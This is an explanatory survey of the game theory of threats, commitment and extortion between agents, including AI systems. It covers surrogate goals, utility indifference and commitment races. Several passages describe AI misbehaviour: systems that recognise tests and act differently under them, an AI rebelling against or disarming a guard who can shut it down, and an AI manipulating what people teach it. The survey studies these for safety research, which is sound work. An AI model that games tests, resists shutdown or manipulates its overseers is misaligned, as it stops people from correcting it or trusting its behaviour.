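An agent may also be unsure whether it is being simulated. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), two agents watch simulations of themselves that look identical to reality and may contain further simulations. Either agent could gain by defecting only in reality, but at any given moment it is probably in a simulation, where defecting would make the other agent defect too, so both can cooperate in equilibrium. If Bob receives a threat, he might similarly reason that he could be in Alice's simulation, where refusing does him no harm and may stop her from making the real threat.

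### When others cannot see a commitment clearly

Bob's refusal deters Alice only if she notices it. Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that even a slight chance of misreading the first player's move can eliminate the advantage of moving first. Turocy (2016) works through Bagwell's example in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. A leader and a follower each choose S or C. The table lists the leader's payoff first.

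| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5 / 2 | 3 / 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6 / 3 | 4 / 4 |

If they choose at the same time, the leader does better with C whatever the follower does, so both play C and the leader gets 4. If the follower can see the leader's move before choosing, the leader plays S, the follower's best response is S, and the leader gets 5.

Now suppose the follower sees the leader's move correctly only 99% of the time. If both players expected the leader to play S for certain, the follower would treat any sign of C as an error and play S regardless. The leader could then switch to C and get 6. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomises, both play C, so the leader gains nothing by committing.

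Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that this depends on ruling out random choices. Turocy's numbers allow two more equilibria, one where the leader plays S 99% of the time and one where it plays S 1% of the time. In the first, the follower responds to the signal, and the leader gets about 4.99, almost as much as with perfect observation. This kind of equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least three times in four.

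A small cost of observing the leader's action has a similar effect to noise. Morgan and Vardy (2013) show that in many standard games it leads to the same equilibrium payoffs as if nobody could observe the action. Commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, explain why these results may matter less in practice. A follower who is already certain what the leader has done learns nothing by looking, but real people are rarely that certain, and anyone in doubt has a reason to look and to believe what they see. An experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000) varied the quality of the signal across four versions of a similar game, and experienced players did not behave as Bagwell's result predicts. However, *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*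 (1997) compares several processes by which players might learn or imitate each other, and all but one can end with no effective commitment.

Bob is better placed than Bagwell's leader, because refusing is already part of one equilibrium in his game with Alice, and noise doesn't remove it. But noise also allows the other equilibrium, in which he pays. If Alice is certain that Bob pays, she dismisses any sign of refusal as a misreading and threatens him anyway. Committing to refuse would then cost him $10,000 instead of $1,000, so he pays, as she expected. For a new AI system, Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's point seems more realistic, since outsiders would probably start out unsure what it does.

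### What Alice believes about systems like Bob

The main objection to opacity is that if Alice is unsure about Bob, she will fall back on what she knows about similar agents. Suppose she thinks that 60% of systems like Bob pay. She expects to gain 1,500 × 0.6 − 500 = $400 by threatening him, so she does. If Bob never pays, she has no way of knowing that, and both lose when he refuses.

Opaque agents of the same kind in effect share one reputation. Alice threatens them all if more than a third would pay, and otherwise has no reason to threaten any of them, including those that would pay. An agent that pays when threatened saves its owner $9,000, and because nobody can see its policy, paying does little to change what Alice believes about the group. Each developer would therefore like its own agent to pay while the others' agents refuse. If every developer reasons this way, nearly all the agents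 will pay and Alice will threaten them.

Bob can escape from this if Alice gets some evidence about him in particular. Suppose she sees a sign of whether he pays or refuses, and the sign is right with probability *a* in either case. After a sign that he refuses, the chance that he would nevertheless pay is

0.6(1 − *a*) / (0.6(1 − *a*) + 0.4*a*).

This is one in three or less if *a* is at least 75%, so even a fairly unreliable sign can deter her. If she had initially thought that 95% of such systems pay, the sign would need to be right about 97% of the time. Bob also has reason to want a sign more accurate than the minimum, because at 75% she mistakes him for a payer one time in four, which costs him $2,500 on average, compared with $100 at 99%.

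Opacity and unresponsiveness therefore conflict. An unresponsive Bob wants Alice to know his policy, because hiding it would remove most of the protection it gives him. But the password example suggests that an agent could publish its rule for dealing with threats while keeping its random draws, passwords and other details secret.

### Why silence looks like weakness

If Bob could prove that he refuses, keeping quiet might itself count as evidence that he pays. Economists have a result about this called *unravelling*. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of Duke University lecture slides, credits it to independent papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. In the usual version, each manager knows how much their firm is worth and can prove it to investors. If no firms disclosed anything, investors would value them all at the average, so the managers of the best firms would gain by disclosing.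 The average for the silent firms would then fall, which would give the next best a reason to disclose, and so on until investors assume the worst about any firm that stays silent.

The argument also applies to threats. Imagine five systems that pay 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time when threatened. If all are silent about their policies, Alice expects a 40% chance of payment and an average gain of $100 from threatening one. The first system can avoid threats by proving that it never pays. The average among the rest is then 50%, and the second system can protect itself in the same way, since 20% is below the threshold at which a threat becomes profitable. The other three pay 60% of the time on average, so Alice expects to gain $400 by threatening a silent system. Unravelling can stop there, because Alice would still threaten the third system if it proved that it pays 40% of the time.

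In this example, Bob's silence would lead others to group him with the systems most likely to pay, even if he never does. But according to the Duke slides, this result holds only if disclosure costs nothing and the market knows that the manager always has the information. *Disclosure models* (Jiang, 2025) also covers cases where managers have reasons to withhold it. An AI developer could easily meet neither condition. Publishing a system's code may give away trade secrets, and the developer may not know what the system would do under threat, or may know but be unable to prove it. Announcing that the system refuses to pay would not count as disclosure, because the developer of a system that pays could announce the same thing.

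When some systems can't prove anything, silence is weaker evidence that a system would pay. If half of the systems across the example's five types lack proof, the silent ones pay about 48% of the time on average, rather than 60%. Alice would still expect to gain about $213 by threatening one of them, so a Bob without proof is not safe.

Bond and Zeng (2018) add that silence may be the safest choice for someone who doesn't know what the audience wants. Bob might face this problem with strangers if some would like proof that he never gives way and others would take their business elsewhere because of it. They also cite a finding by Bederson and colleagues that restaurants with the very best hygiene ratings do not display them, while those with slightly lower ratings do, to stand out from the ones below them. So silence does not always look like weakness, although customers have other ways to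 judge a restaurant and Alice may have no other way to judge Bob.

### How opaque a deployed AI can be

Anyone who can query an AI system, or run a copy of it, can test threats on it before making a real one. If a copy of Bob refuses eight test threats in a row, Alice can reject, at the usual 95% level, the hypothesis that Bob pays more than one time in three, because a system that did would refuse all eight less than 4% of the time. With a demand of $5,000, the threshold falls to about 9%, and she would need 32 refusals in a row. She could run either number of tests without much trouble if each one takes little effort. Keeping Bob's code secret or making it complex would not stop her, since she only has to watch what the copy does.

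Such tests show Alice how likely Bob is to give each answer, but not which one he will give on a given occasion. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies given the same threat may respond differently. If Alice can also reproduce the random draws, or if the operator has turned the randomness off, a copy may show her exactly how Bob will answer. But a copy of the underlying model may lack the private instructions and memory of the system she means to threaten. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) add that the other party might supply fake code or change it after sharing it. They also note that simulation works only if the simulated agent can't tell that it is in a simulation, which may be harder to ensure as AI systems become more capable.

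Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) address this last difficulty in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. They argue, partly from examples of existing AI systems, that tests will remain informative about how a system behaves in deployment only if testers account for the possibility that it understands its circumstances and reasons strategically. Their position paper does not measure how accurately an outsider could predict a system's response to a threat, but it gives a reason to doubt that copying a system would always make it transparent.

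This kind of opacity would be bad for Bob if he really does refuse. Suppose the systems that pay can recognise a test and refuse while it lasts, to discourage anyone who is watching. Every system then refuses all eight test threats, Alice learns nothing, and she goes back to her estimate that 60% of them pay. Bob would need evidence that doesn't depend on how he behaves under test. The time lock on a bank vault is an example, and a developer could likewise show that a system has no access to the money a threatener would demand.

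## The case for an agent that others cannot harm or reward

If Bob refuses threats, he still loses $10,000 if Alice wrongly thinks he will pay, or if she commits to her threat before she learns his policy. An insulated Bob doesn't care whether she presses the button, so he loses nothing in either case, even if she only wants to hurt him. Alice can't bribe him either, because she has nothing he wants.

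### Measuring Alice's leverage

*Leverage* is the difference between the best and the worst that one agent can do to another's goals. Let *U*(*a*, *b*) be Bob's payoff, or utility, when Alice does *a* and he does *b*. Her leverage over him is

*L*(*b*) = max over *a* of *U*(*a*, *b*) − min over *a* of *U*(*a*, *b*).

If Alice can affect Bob only through the button, the best she can do for him is let him keep his $10,000, and the worst is leave him with $0, so her leverage is $10,000. If she can also give him her own $10,000, the best she can do is leave him with $20,000, and her leverage doubles. Half of that is power to harm him, and half is power to reward him.

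Bob is fully insulated from Alice if *L*(*b*) is zero for every action *b* he might take. His best action is the same whatever she does, so neither a threat nor an offer gives him a reason to act differently. Pursuing his goals is enough to make him unresponsive to both, without a prior commitment or an unusual decision theory.

Partial insulation also helps. If Bob moves some of his money to a place the button can't reach, that limits what Alice can demand, because he has no reason to pay more than he could lose. In the table, Alice demands almost all of what Bob could lose, and carrying out the threat still costs her $500.

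| Share of Bob's money out of reach | Most he can lose | Threat profitable if he pays more often than |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | 5% |
| 90% | $1,000 | 33% |
| 99% | $100 | 83% |
| All | $0 | Never |

These figures depend on Alice wanting money, which is worth as much to Bob as to her. If he instead holds a password that is worth $1 million to her and nothing to him, he would give it up to save even $100. Threatening him is profitable if he gives in to more than about one threat in 2,000. An agent that looks after things other people value far more than it does therefore needs almost complete insulation.

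### Putting Bob's assets out of reach

Physical safeguards can reduce leverage. Suppose Bob's $10,000 consists of data, and Alice can wipe his main server. If he keeps three backups and she has an independent 10% chance of reaching each, her chance of destroying everything is one in a thousand, and his expected loss falls to $10. He gets much less protection if one stolen password opens all three. Backups also don't reduce the leverage she gets from offering rewards or threatening to publish the data, and each copy is one more thing to steal. Isolating Bob would deal with more of these problems, but it would also cut him off from information and from people he might trade with.

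*Factors of extortion scenarios* considers splitting up as another defence. Suppose Alice's button takes $1,000 from each of ten people instead of $10,000 from Bob. If the ten reliably retaliate together, she has less to gain from threatening any one of them and just as much to lose. If they don't, she can threaten them one at a time. Threatening all ten at once is difficult, because each may refuse in the hope that the others will pay. Baumann thinks advanced AI systems might be able to split up this way, but he isn't confident it would help and acknowledges that joining together might work better.

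### Changing what Bob cares about

The other way is to change the agent's goals. A designer could limit Bob to short tasks, so that he cares only about the invoices he processes before five o'clock. Threats about tomorrow would then not influence him, though a threat to cut his power at four still would.

A designer could also put a floor on Bob's utility. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* mentions a proposal by Stuart Armstrong to reduce the size of threats by cutting off an agent's utility function at a certain level. If Bob regards having less than $8,000 as no worse than having $8,000, the button costs him the equivalent of $2,000, and he won't pay more than that to stop it. But he also has no reason to save his last $8,000 from a fire. The floor has an effect only if it makes him indifferent between some outcomes. Rescaling all his utilities to fit between 0 and 1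 wouldn't change his choices.

### Armstrong's utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) also worked out a method for making an agent indifferent to one particular event. The example is an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, with a guard ready to blow it up if it turns against people. But a capable AI would first seize the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong aimed to remove its reason for doing so by making it indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

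The method starts with a random event *X*, such as a quantum measurement, connected to the detonator. If *X* = 1, which is very likely, the explosives go off, and if *X* = 0 they don't. Next, group together all possible worlds that have the same history up to *X*. Call one such group *E*, and divide it into *E*₁, where *X* = 1, and *E*₀, where *X* = 0. Let *u* be the AI's original utility function and *U*(*S*) the average utility of the worlds in a set *S*, weighted by their probability. The new utility function *v* is the same as *u* except in the worlds in *E*₁, where

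*v* = *u* − *U*(*E*₁) + *U*(*E*₀).

The correction raises or lowers the utility of every world in *E*₁ by the same amount, so that the average utility in *E*₁ matches that in *E*₀. Armstrong proves that an AI maximising *v* makes the same decisions until *X* happens, whatever the probability that *X* = 1.

For example, suppose the AI can rebel immediately or disarm the explosives first. Rebelling immediately is worth 80 to it if the explosives fail and 0 if they go off, which they do 99% of the time. Disarming them first adds a risk of getting caught, so that plan is worth 70. Under *u*, an immediate rebellion is worth 0.8 on average, so the AI tries to disarm the explosives first. The correction adds 80 to the AI's utility in worlds where the explosives go off. An immediate rebellion is then worth 80 however likely the explosives are to go off, so the AI rebels without disarming them and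 the guard can destroy it.

Armstrong designed the method to preserve human control over an AI, but it also means that the guard can no longer deter the AI by threatening to destroy it, even though the guard can still do so. Armstrong (2015) later used an indifferent agent in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* to address a different problem. An AI that learns its values from people may have a motive to manipulate what they teach it.

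To apply the method to Bob, a designer could add $10,000 to his valuation of every world in which Alice presses the button after he refuses. Refusing would then be worth $10,000 to him and paying would be worth $9,000, so he would refuse. A technical problem arises if Alice is certain to press the button, because the correction relies on worlds in which he refuses and she doesn't press it, and these have zero probability. Armstrong warns that such cases can make the calculation divide zero by zero, which is one reason he prefers a quantum event. A fuse that randomly blocks the button one time in a million would avoid the problem, and the designer could make Bob indifferent to whether the fuse works.

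One commenter on the LessWrong post *ai indifference through utility manipulation* doubted that an AI's utility function would be a separate piece of code that anyone could correct. Another pointed out that the AI would still hide its plans from the guard, who might have other ways to shut it down. Armstrong agreed that the explosives were not an ideal example. He suggested using the method on an AI that answers questions. Its designers would send its answers through a channel with a tiny chance of deleting them, and make the AI indifferent to the deletion. The AI would then behave as though nobody would ever read its answers.

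Armstrong first conceded in this discussion that an offer such as "I will give you this valuable item if you kill yourself" would break the indifference. After returning to the formal version, he concluded that the correction cancels offers made beforehand that depend on how *X* turns out. A reward for giving up indifference itself would still work. His 2010 paper describes the corresponding threat, in which someone swears to blow up any AI with this kind of utility function. That threat would give an AI able to rewrite its own goals a reason to remove the correction.

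### Why caring about a task creates leverage

A more general problem applies to both the physical route and the route through goals. Suppose completing a task is worth *S* to Bob, and Alice can make his chance of success as low as *q*₀ or as high as *q*₁. Her leverage over him is then

*L* = *S* × (*q*₁ − *q*₀).

If delivering a cargo is worth $10,000 to Bob and Alice can move his chance of success between 20% and 95%, her leverage over him is $7,500. Her leverage is zero only if Bob doesn't care about the delivery or Alice can't affect his chance of success.

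Others may be unable to harm or reward an agent because it is indifferent to what they do or because it is out of their reach. If a designer makes a security guard indifferent to theft, nobody can extort anything from him by threatening to rob the vault, but he also has no reason to lock it. Nobody can help or hinder a space probe that has travelled beyond anyone's reach and whose only goal is to record cosmic rays accurately, but few useful jobs are like that. An agent that buys supplies, answers customers or manages money needs other people to do certain things, and they can threaten not to do them.

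Partial insulation is more realistic. Bob could be indifferent to his own destruction and still care about the delivery. Alice would then gain nothing by threatening to destroy him, but she could still threaten him with a roadblock.

### Threats against the people Bob works for

Suppose Bob manages the $10,000 for an owner, Carol, and nothing Alice does to Bob bothers him. If he cares what happens to Carol, Alice can threaten to harm Carol instead. Baumann makes this point about AI systems that infer what people want and try to provide it. If another AI tried to extort such a system, its most effective threat might be to do whatever people want least, such as killing them.

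Making Bob indifferent to Carol would not solve the problem if she can give him orders, because Alice could threaten Carol directly and Carol could tell Bob to pay. The designer would also have to stop Carol from controlling the money, as a time lock stops staff from opening a vault. Insulating only the AI may make things worse by giving threateners a reason to target people instead of machines.

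### Surrogate goals

Baumann's proposal, the *surrogate goal*, would move threats in the opposite direction. An agent adopts an otherwise meaningless goal in the hope that others will threaten that goal instead of something that matters. In his example, the agent comes to care strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across exists. Someone who would have threatened to kill the agent can now threaten to make the sphere. The agent may still give in, but if it refuses and the threatener follows through, the only result is that the sphere exists.

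Suppose Bob pays 40% of the time, so that Alice gains $100 on average by threatening him. Carol loses $1,000 when he pays and $10,000 when he refuses, or $6,400 on average. Now suppose Bob treats a threat by Alice to burn $500 of her own money exactly as he treats the button. If Alice switches to that threat, she still gains $100 on average, so Bob is not strategically absent in either sense, but Carol's average loss falls to $400.

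The new goal shouldn't affect what Bob does when nobody is threatening him, which is why Baumann chose something as rare as a sphere of an exact size. Alice also has to believe that Bob really cares about it. Bob would find it easier to announce the change before making it, because once he has the goal, he might want to hide it to avoid threats against it.

Baumann's most demanding condition, *threatener-neutrality*, is that the change should make threats neither more nor less attractive. If it makes them more attractive, Bob will face more of them. If it makes them less attractive, threateners may punish him to discourage such changes, and they would target his original goals.

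This is hard to achieve when Bob doesn't know what a threat would cost Alice. For example, suppose pressing the button costs some threateners $400 and others $600, and Bob can't tell them apart. If his surrogate threat costs $500, the first group will keep using the button. If he lowers the cost to just under $400, both groups have a reason to switch, but the second group can then profit from a $1,000 demand if he pays more than 29% of the time, rather than the 38% needed with the button. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) analyses this problem with a quantitative model.

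### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. A *Pareto improvement* makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, call a change to a game *safe* if it leaves every player at least as well off as they would have been in the original game, however that game would have turned out. The players don't need to predict the original game's outcome or agree on how likely each possible outcome is.

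In the paper's main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil, and each appoints a representative to decide what to do. If both representatives send troops to claim it, the countries fight a war and each gets a payoff of −3. The countries could instead tell their representatives to send only an unarmed leader or stay out, and to treat a clash between two unarmed leaders as if it were as bad as war. Each country's instructions apply only if the other gives the same ones.

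| Choices | Countries' payoffs in the original game | What the representatives act on in the new game | Countries' payoffs in the new game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claim the desert | −3 / −3 | −3 / −3 | 1 / 1 |
| Only the first claims it | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Only the second claims it | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |
| Neither claims it | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

The representatives face the same strategic problem as before, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume the representatives will solve it the same way. They also assume that nobody chooses an option if another is better whatever the opponent does. Under these assumptions, the only change is that a harmless clash replaces the war. If each representative claims the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

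### The state of the research in 2026

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give surrogate goals to AI agents built on language models. In one of their 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys an advertisement. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn as much of its own money as the rumours would have cost the restaurant. They wanted the agent to give in to both threats equally often.

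Fine-tuning (further training on examples) and a three-step procedure both worked much better than simply instructing the model to adopt the goal. In the three-step procedure, the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat and answers the translation in a fresh context, where it can't see that the original threat was harmless. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the three-step procedure had fewer side effects on other behaviour.

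The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, so those results may not carry over to current models. They also measured how the agents responded, so it remains unclear whether real threateners would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to it. In preliminary tests, even strong models were often as likely to give in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on pineapple pizzas, as to ordinary ones, and the researchers had to add instructions against this. People could pressure an agent with that habit even if they had no leverage over it.

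In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let players first play a symbolic version of their game and commit to real actions depending on how it ends. They found that safe improvements exist in more games if players can also burn money, pay each other or make contracts with outsiders. In tests on randomly generated two-player games, payments between players helped these symbolic games most. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to adopt, because they give the players more ways to divide the gains.

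This choice between improvements is one of the open problems in DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems. Another is that an agent may demand more once it knows that conflict will do less harm, and others may then refuse to take part. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident, for example by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval, even if a war had left no humans alive to give it.

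The agenda also discusses a gap that Oesterheld identified in the argument for these methods. A surrogate goal can improve on Bob's default behaviour and still be worse than another policy, such as refusing all threats. In the example with Carol, the surrogate goal costs her $400 on average. If Bob refused every threat without a surrogate goal, she would lose $10,000 whenever Alice threatened him by mistake, so refusal would be cheaper only if that happened less than 4% of the time. Baumann suggests combining the two by introducing the surrogate goal first, so that if threateners later punish Bob for refusing, they will already be aiming at something harmless.

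## The case that no agent can opt out

Refusing threats protects Bob only because Alice adapts to his policy. Sceptics point out that fixing a policy so that others have to adapt to it is itself a strategic move, and that Alice can make it too. If she binds herself to press the button unless Bob pays, without first finding out whether he would pay, he has to adapt to her.

Alice's behaviour in this case isn't completely fixed, since she presses the button only if her target refuses. But her decision to threaten him is fixed, and no longer depends on how he deals with threats. Yudkowsky uses the example of a rock to argue that a target should act like something that can't respond to pressure, and a threatener can take the same advice.

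### A game of Chicken over who commits

Suppose Alice and Bob can each either commit immediately or look first at what the other has done. Alice commits by binding herself to press the button unless Bob pays, and Bob commits by binding himself never to pay. The table shows what each gains or loses compared with the $10,000 they start with, with Alice's figure first.

| | Bob looks first | Bob commits |
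|---|---|---|
| Alice commits | +$1,000 / −$1,000 | −$500 / −$10,000 |
| Alice looks first | +$500 / −$500 | $0 / $0 |

If only one of them commits, the other gives way, so either Bob pays or Alice makes no threat. If both commit, Bob refuses and Alice presses the button. If both look first, the result depends on who commits next. Assuming, as in the table, that each is equally likely to do so, Alice ends up $500 better off on average and Bob $500 worse off.

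These payoffs have the structure of Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each player does best by committing while the other looks, second best when both look, third best by looking while the other commits, and worst when both commit. This ranking doesn't depend on the even odds in the bottom left cell, as long as either player might get in first.

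The game has one equilibrium in which Alice commits and Bob gives way, and another in which the roles are reversed. In a third, Alice commits one time in 19 and Bob commits half the time, so both commit about 2.6% of the time.

Bob should commit without looking only if he thinks the chance that Alice has already committed is below 1 in 19, or about 5%. Looking saves him $9,000 if she has committed and costs him $500 on average if she hasn't. For Alice, looking saves $500 if Bob has committed and costs $500 on average if he hasn't, so she should commit without looking whenever she thinks the chance that he has committed is below 50%. Both players can use the same reasoning, but in this example the threatener can take a much greater risk than the target.

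### Commitment races

When both sides see this, they may enter what Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, calls a *commitment race*, where each tries to bind itself before it learns what the other has done. Kokotajlo is concerned with agents that choose actions purely for their expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives other people create. Such an agent might still refuse to give a school bully its lunch money if paying would invite more bullying, but Kokotajlo thinks reputation won't always matter enough to prevent bigger threats.

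An agent goes first in this race if it commits before learning about the other's commitments, even if it doesn't act earlier in time. It can learn about those commitments just by thinking. If Bob works out that Alice has probably bound herself, he has a reason to pay, even if he has never heard from her. An agent may therefore feel pressure to commit before it has thought very much. Kokotajlo describes a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how badly this would have gone if she had been able to bind herself to do it.

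Two agents can also end up in conflict when neither is trying to exploit the other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each modify themselves to punish bullies severely, but one defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Suppose they have to divide 100 units of computing power, and the second AI can use only 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, so each AI gets 50 units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first AI gets about 67 units and the second about 33. If each AI favours the solution that gives it more, their demands add up to about 117 units, and each regards the other as a bully.

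The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a simpler example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before they find out that the demands are incompatible. Each AI could instead commit to demanding 60% unless the other has made a conflicting commitment. But an AI that is known to back down when demands conflict gives others a reason to demand more, so both may prefer to keep their commitments unconditional.

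An obvious objection is that a sophisticated AI would foresee this problem and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the AI would weigh thinking longer against committing early, and that the benefits of committing early would push it to commit much sooner than it otherwise should, possibly before it is wise enough to see the problem. He is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on them.

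### Updatelessness

An agent is *updateless* if it follows the policy that looked best before it received some information, even when that information makes a different action look better. The usual example is *counterfactual mugging*. Someone tosses a fair coin and, if it lands tails, gives $10,000 to anyone he predicts would have paid him $100 after heads. The coin lands heads, and he asks for the $100. Paying now gains nothing, but before the toss a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays. Logical decision theory is updateless about what the agent observes, so if Bob follows it, he still refuses to pay after Alice has threatened him.

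Instead of rushing to commit, an updateless Bob could wait until he faced a threat and then do whatever a wiser version of his past self would have committed to. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, accepts that this might prevent careless commitments, such as those of an agent that hadn't thought of another fair way to divide things. Even this limited benefit assumes that the agent can reason this way when it matters and can convince others that it does.

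Making both sides updateless doesn't help. Each avoids letting its decision depend on the other's demand, because that would weaken its bargaining position. According to DiGiovanni, this effectively returns them to a simultaneous game of Chicken, where each has reason to be aggressive if its initial beliefs suggest that the other will give way. Those initial beliefs may differ. If Alice initially thinks Bob is 40% likely to commit, and Bob thinks Alice is 4% likely to, both should commit without looking. Alice then loses $500 and Bob loses everything, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

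Bob therefore has to trade off learning against bargaining power. An updateless agent can still take in information, but it has to decide which information may affect what it does. If Bob lets his answer depend on whether Alice has committed, he avoids the collision but gives her a reason to commit. If he doesn't, committing no longer gets her paid, but he loses $10,000 if he has misjudged her. Learning everything and choosing afterwards what to use doesn't solve this, because Alice can still influence him if that choice depends on what she has done. If it doesn't, learning what she has done makes no difference to his answer.

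The right balance depends on which agents Bob is likely to meet, and he may know very little about them if he has to settle his policy early. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, which creates the same pressure to hurry. He resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and was later glad he hadn't been able to commit to it.

### Agents that pose as natural hazards

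If Bob refuses to give in to threats but still dodges falling rocks, Alice may do better by looking like a falling rock. This problem came up in the LessWrong discussion that produced the rock with "$9" painted on it. The original post recommended giving in to threats only with a probability low enough to make them unprofitable, and treating a stone with "Threat" written on it the same way. One commenter objected that a driver should obviously swerve if a boulder rolls towards the car, or if an animal too simple to predict the driver's reasoning runs into the road. Other agents would then gain by looking like part of nature, or by never trying to model anyone else in detail.

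The post's author replied that your response should depend on whether someone created the hazard to influence you. If swerving doesn't cause more boulders to come your way, you should swerve. If an agent has turned itself into a boulder because it expects people to swerve, it is making a threat, even if it never thought about you in particular. Tenants should likewise pay rent if the landlord would otherwise evict them to let the flat to someone else, because the landlord would want to do that anyway. Another commenter added that if an agent sends a boulder, or a subordinate with no power to negotiate, and benefits from the result, the sender is the agent to consider.

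This answers the objection in principle, but Bob has to know where the hazard came from. Suppose he can't tell Alice's fake boulders from natural ones. Swerving costs him $1,000, a collision costs him $10,000, and a fake boulder has the same payoffs for Alice as her original threat. To make fake boulders unprofitable, he can't swerve more than one time in three. Each natural boulder then costs him $7,000 on average instead of $1,000. Limiting how often he swerves is worthwhile only if always swerving would attract more than six fake boulders for every natural one. If natural hazards are common enough, Bob should swerve every time and accept that Alice will sometimes exploit him.

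Bob can reduce the problem by asking who benefits when he swerves, since a disguise only helps Alice if his reaction benefits her. But the two tests in the author's reply can give different answers. Suppose a species of animal charges at people because its ancestors got food whenever people ran away. Nobody created the animal to influence anyone, yet running away encourages more charges. A policy that aims to discourage threats would have to count such cases too, even though there is no threatener.

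### Games that commitments do not change

Whether Bob can stay out of a commitment race also depends on the game he is in. In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) study *absolute commitments*, which are irrevocable and can depend on the content of other players' commitments. The clearest current examples are smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that their creators can't control after deploying them. Other people can usually read them, and one contract can in principle react to another's code.

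One of their examples concerns the secret letters in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. A letter ordering retaliation might deter an attack. But suppose spies report that the enemy will read the letter and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the letter calls for retaliation. Ordering retaliation would then bring about the attack, while forbidding retaliation would leave Britain defenceless. Alice puts Bob in the same position if she arranges to press the button unless his policy is to pay.

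Landis and Schwartzbach call a game *Stackelberg resilient* if the players' equilibrium payoffs stay the same when they can make absolute commitments, whatever order they commit in. The name comes from Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. Landis and Schwartzbach use *subgame perfect equilibrium*, which requires each player's policy to be a best response from every point in the game onward. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out when the time came.

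Their simplest example of a game that fails the test has two players. The second has a coin and can keep it or give it to the first, who can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitments, the second player keeps the coin, because the first would never want to carry out the threat. If the first player can commit to annihilation unless it gets the coin, the second hands it over. But if the second player can commit earlier to keeping the coin whatever the first commits to, the first has no reason to make the threat, so, as with Alice and Bob, the player who commits first ends up with the coin.

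For two-player games where everyone can see every move, Landis and Schwartzbach use a simple rule, taken from earlier work by Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, to find what a leader can obtain through threats. Let *A* and *B* be two sets of possible outcomes, and let *x*₂ and *y*₂ be the follower's payoffs from outcomes *x* and *y*. By threatening outcomes in *B*, the leader can make the follower accept any outcome in

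{*x* in *A* : *y*₂ < *x*₂ for some *y* in *B*}.

If Alice leads, she can make Bob pay, because paying leaves him with $9,000 and the button leaves him with nothing. Her own loss from the button isn't part of the rule, since nobody doubts that she will carry out an absolute commitment. But if Bob is fully insulated, refusing is never worse for him than paying, so under the rule she can't make him pay. The sceptics' argument therefore works much better against unresponsive agents than against insulated ones, although few useful agents could be fully insulated.

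A game is obviously resilient if all the players have the same favourite outcome and would reach it anyway, because nobody gains by committing. Other cases are harder to recognise. Landis and Schwartzbach analyse two published escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete, and find that only one is resilient. In the other, the seller can make a commitment that forces the buyer to dispute delivery of an item that did arrive, and so to lose a deposit.

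They also prove that a game that is resilient when some number of players can commit stays resilient when fewer can. A designer who has shown that a marketplace is safe when every trader can commit therefore doesn't need to check the cases where only some can. However, testing for resilience is NP-hard in games with more than two players, so no known method is efficient in every case. Testing is easy only in simple cases, such as two-player games where all moves are visible. These results suggest that a developer could sometimes protect an AI by choosing the rules under which it deals with others, but they don't help much if the AI meets strangers outside any agreed system.

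### How optimists reply

Optimists argue that conflict is costly for threateners too, so intelligent ones will avoid it. In the table, a collision costs Alice only $500. If it cost her $10,000, as it does Bob, she should commit blind only if she thought he was less than 5% likely to have committed. High costs do make races less attractive, so this part of the optimists' case is more than an assumption. But it doesn't rule out conflict. DiGiovanni points out that a strategy can be an agent's best choice given what it knows when it commits, even if both sides later wish they had avoided the fight. If Alice is confident enough that Bob will give way, she should still take the risk.

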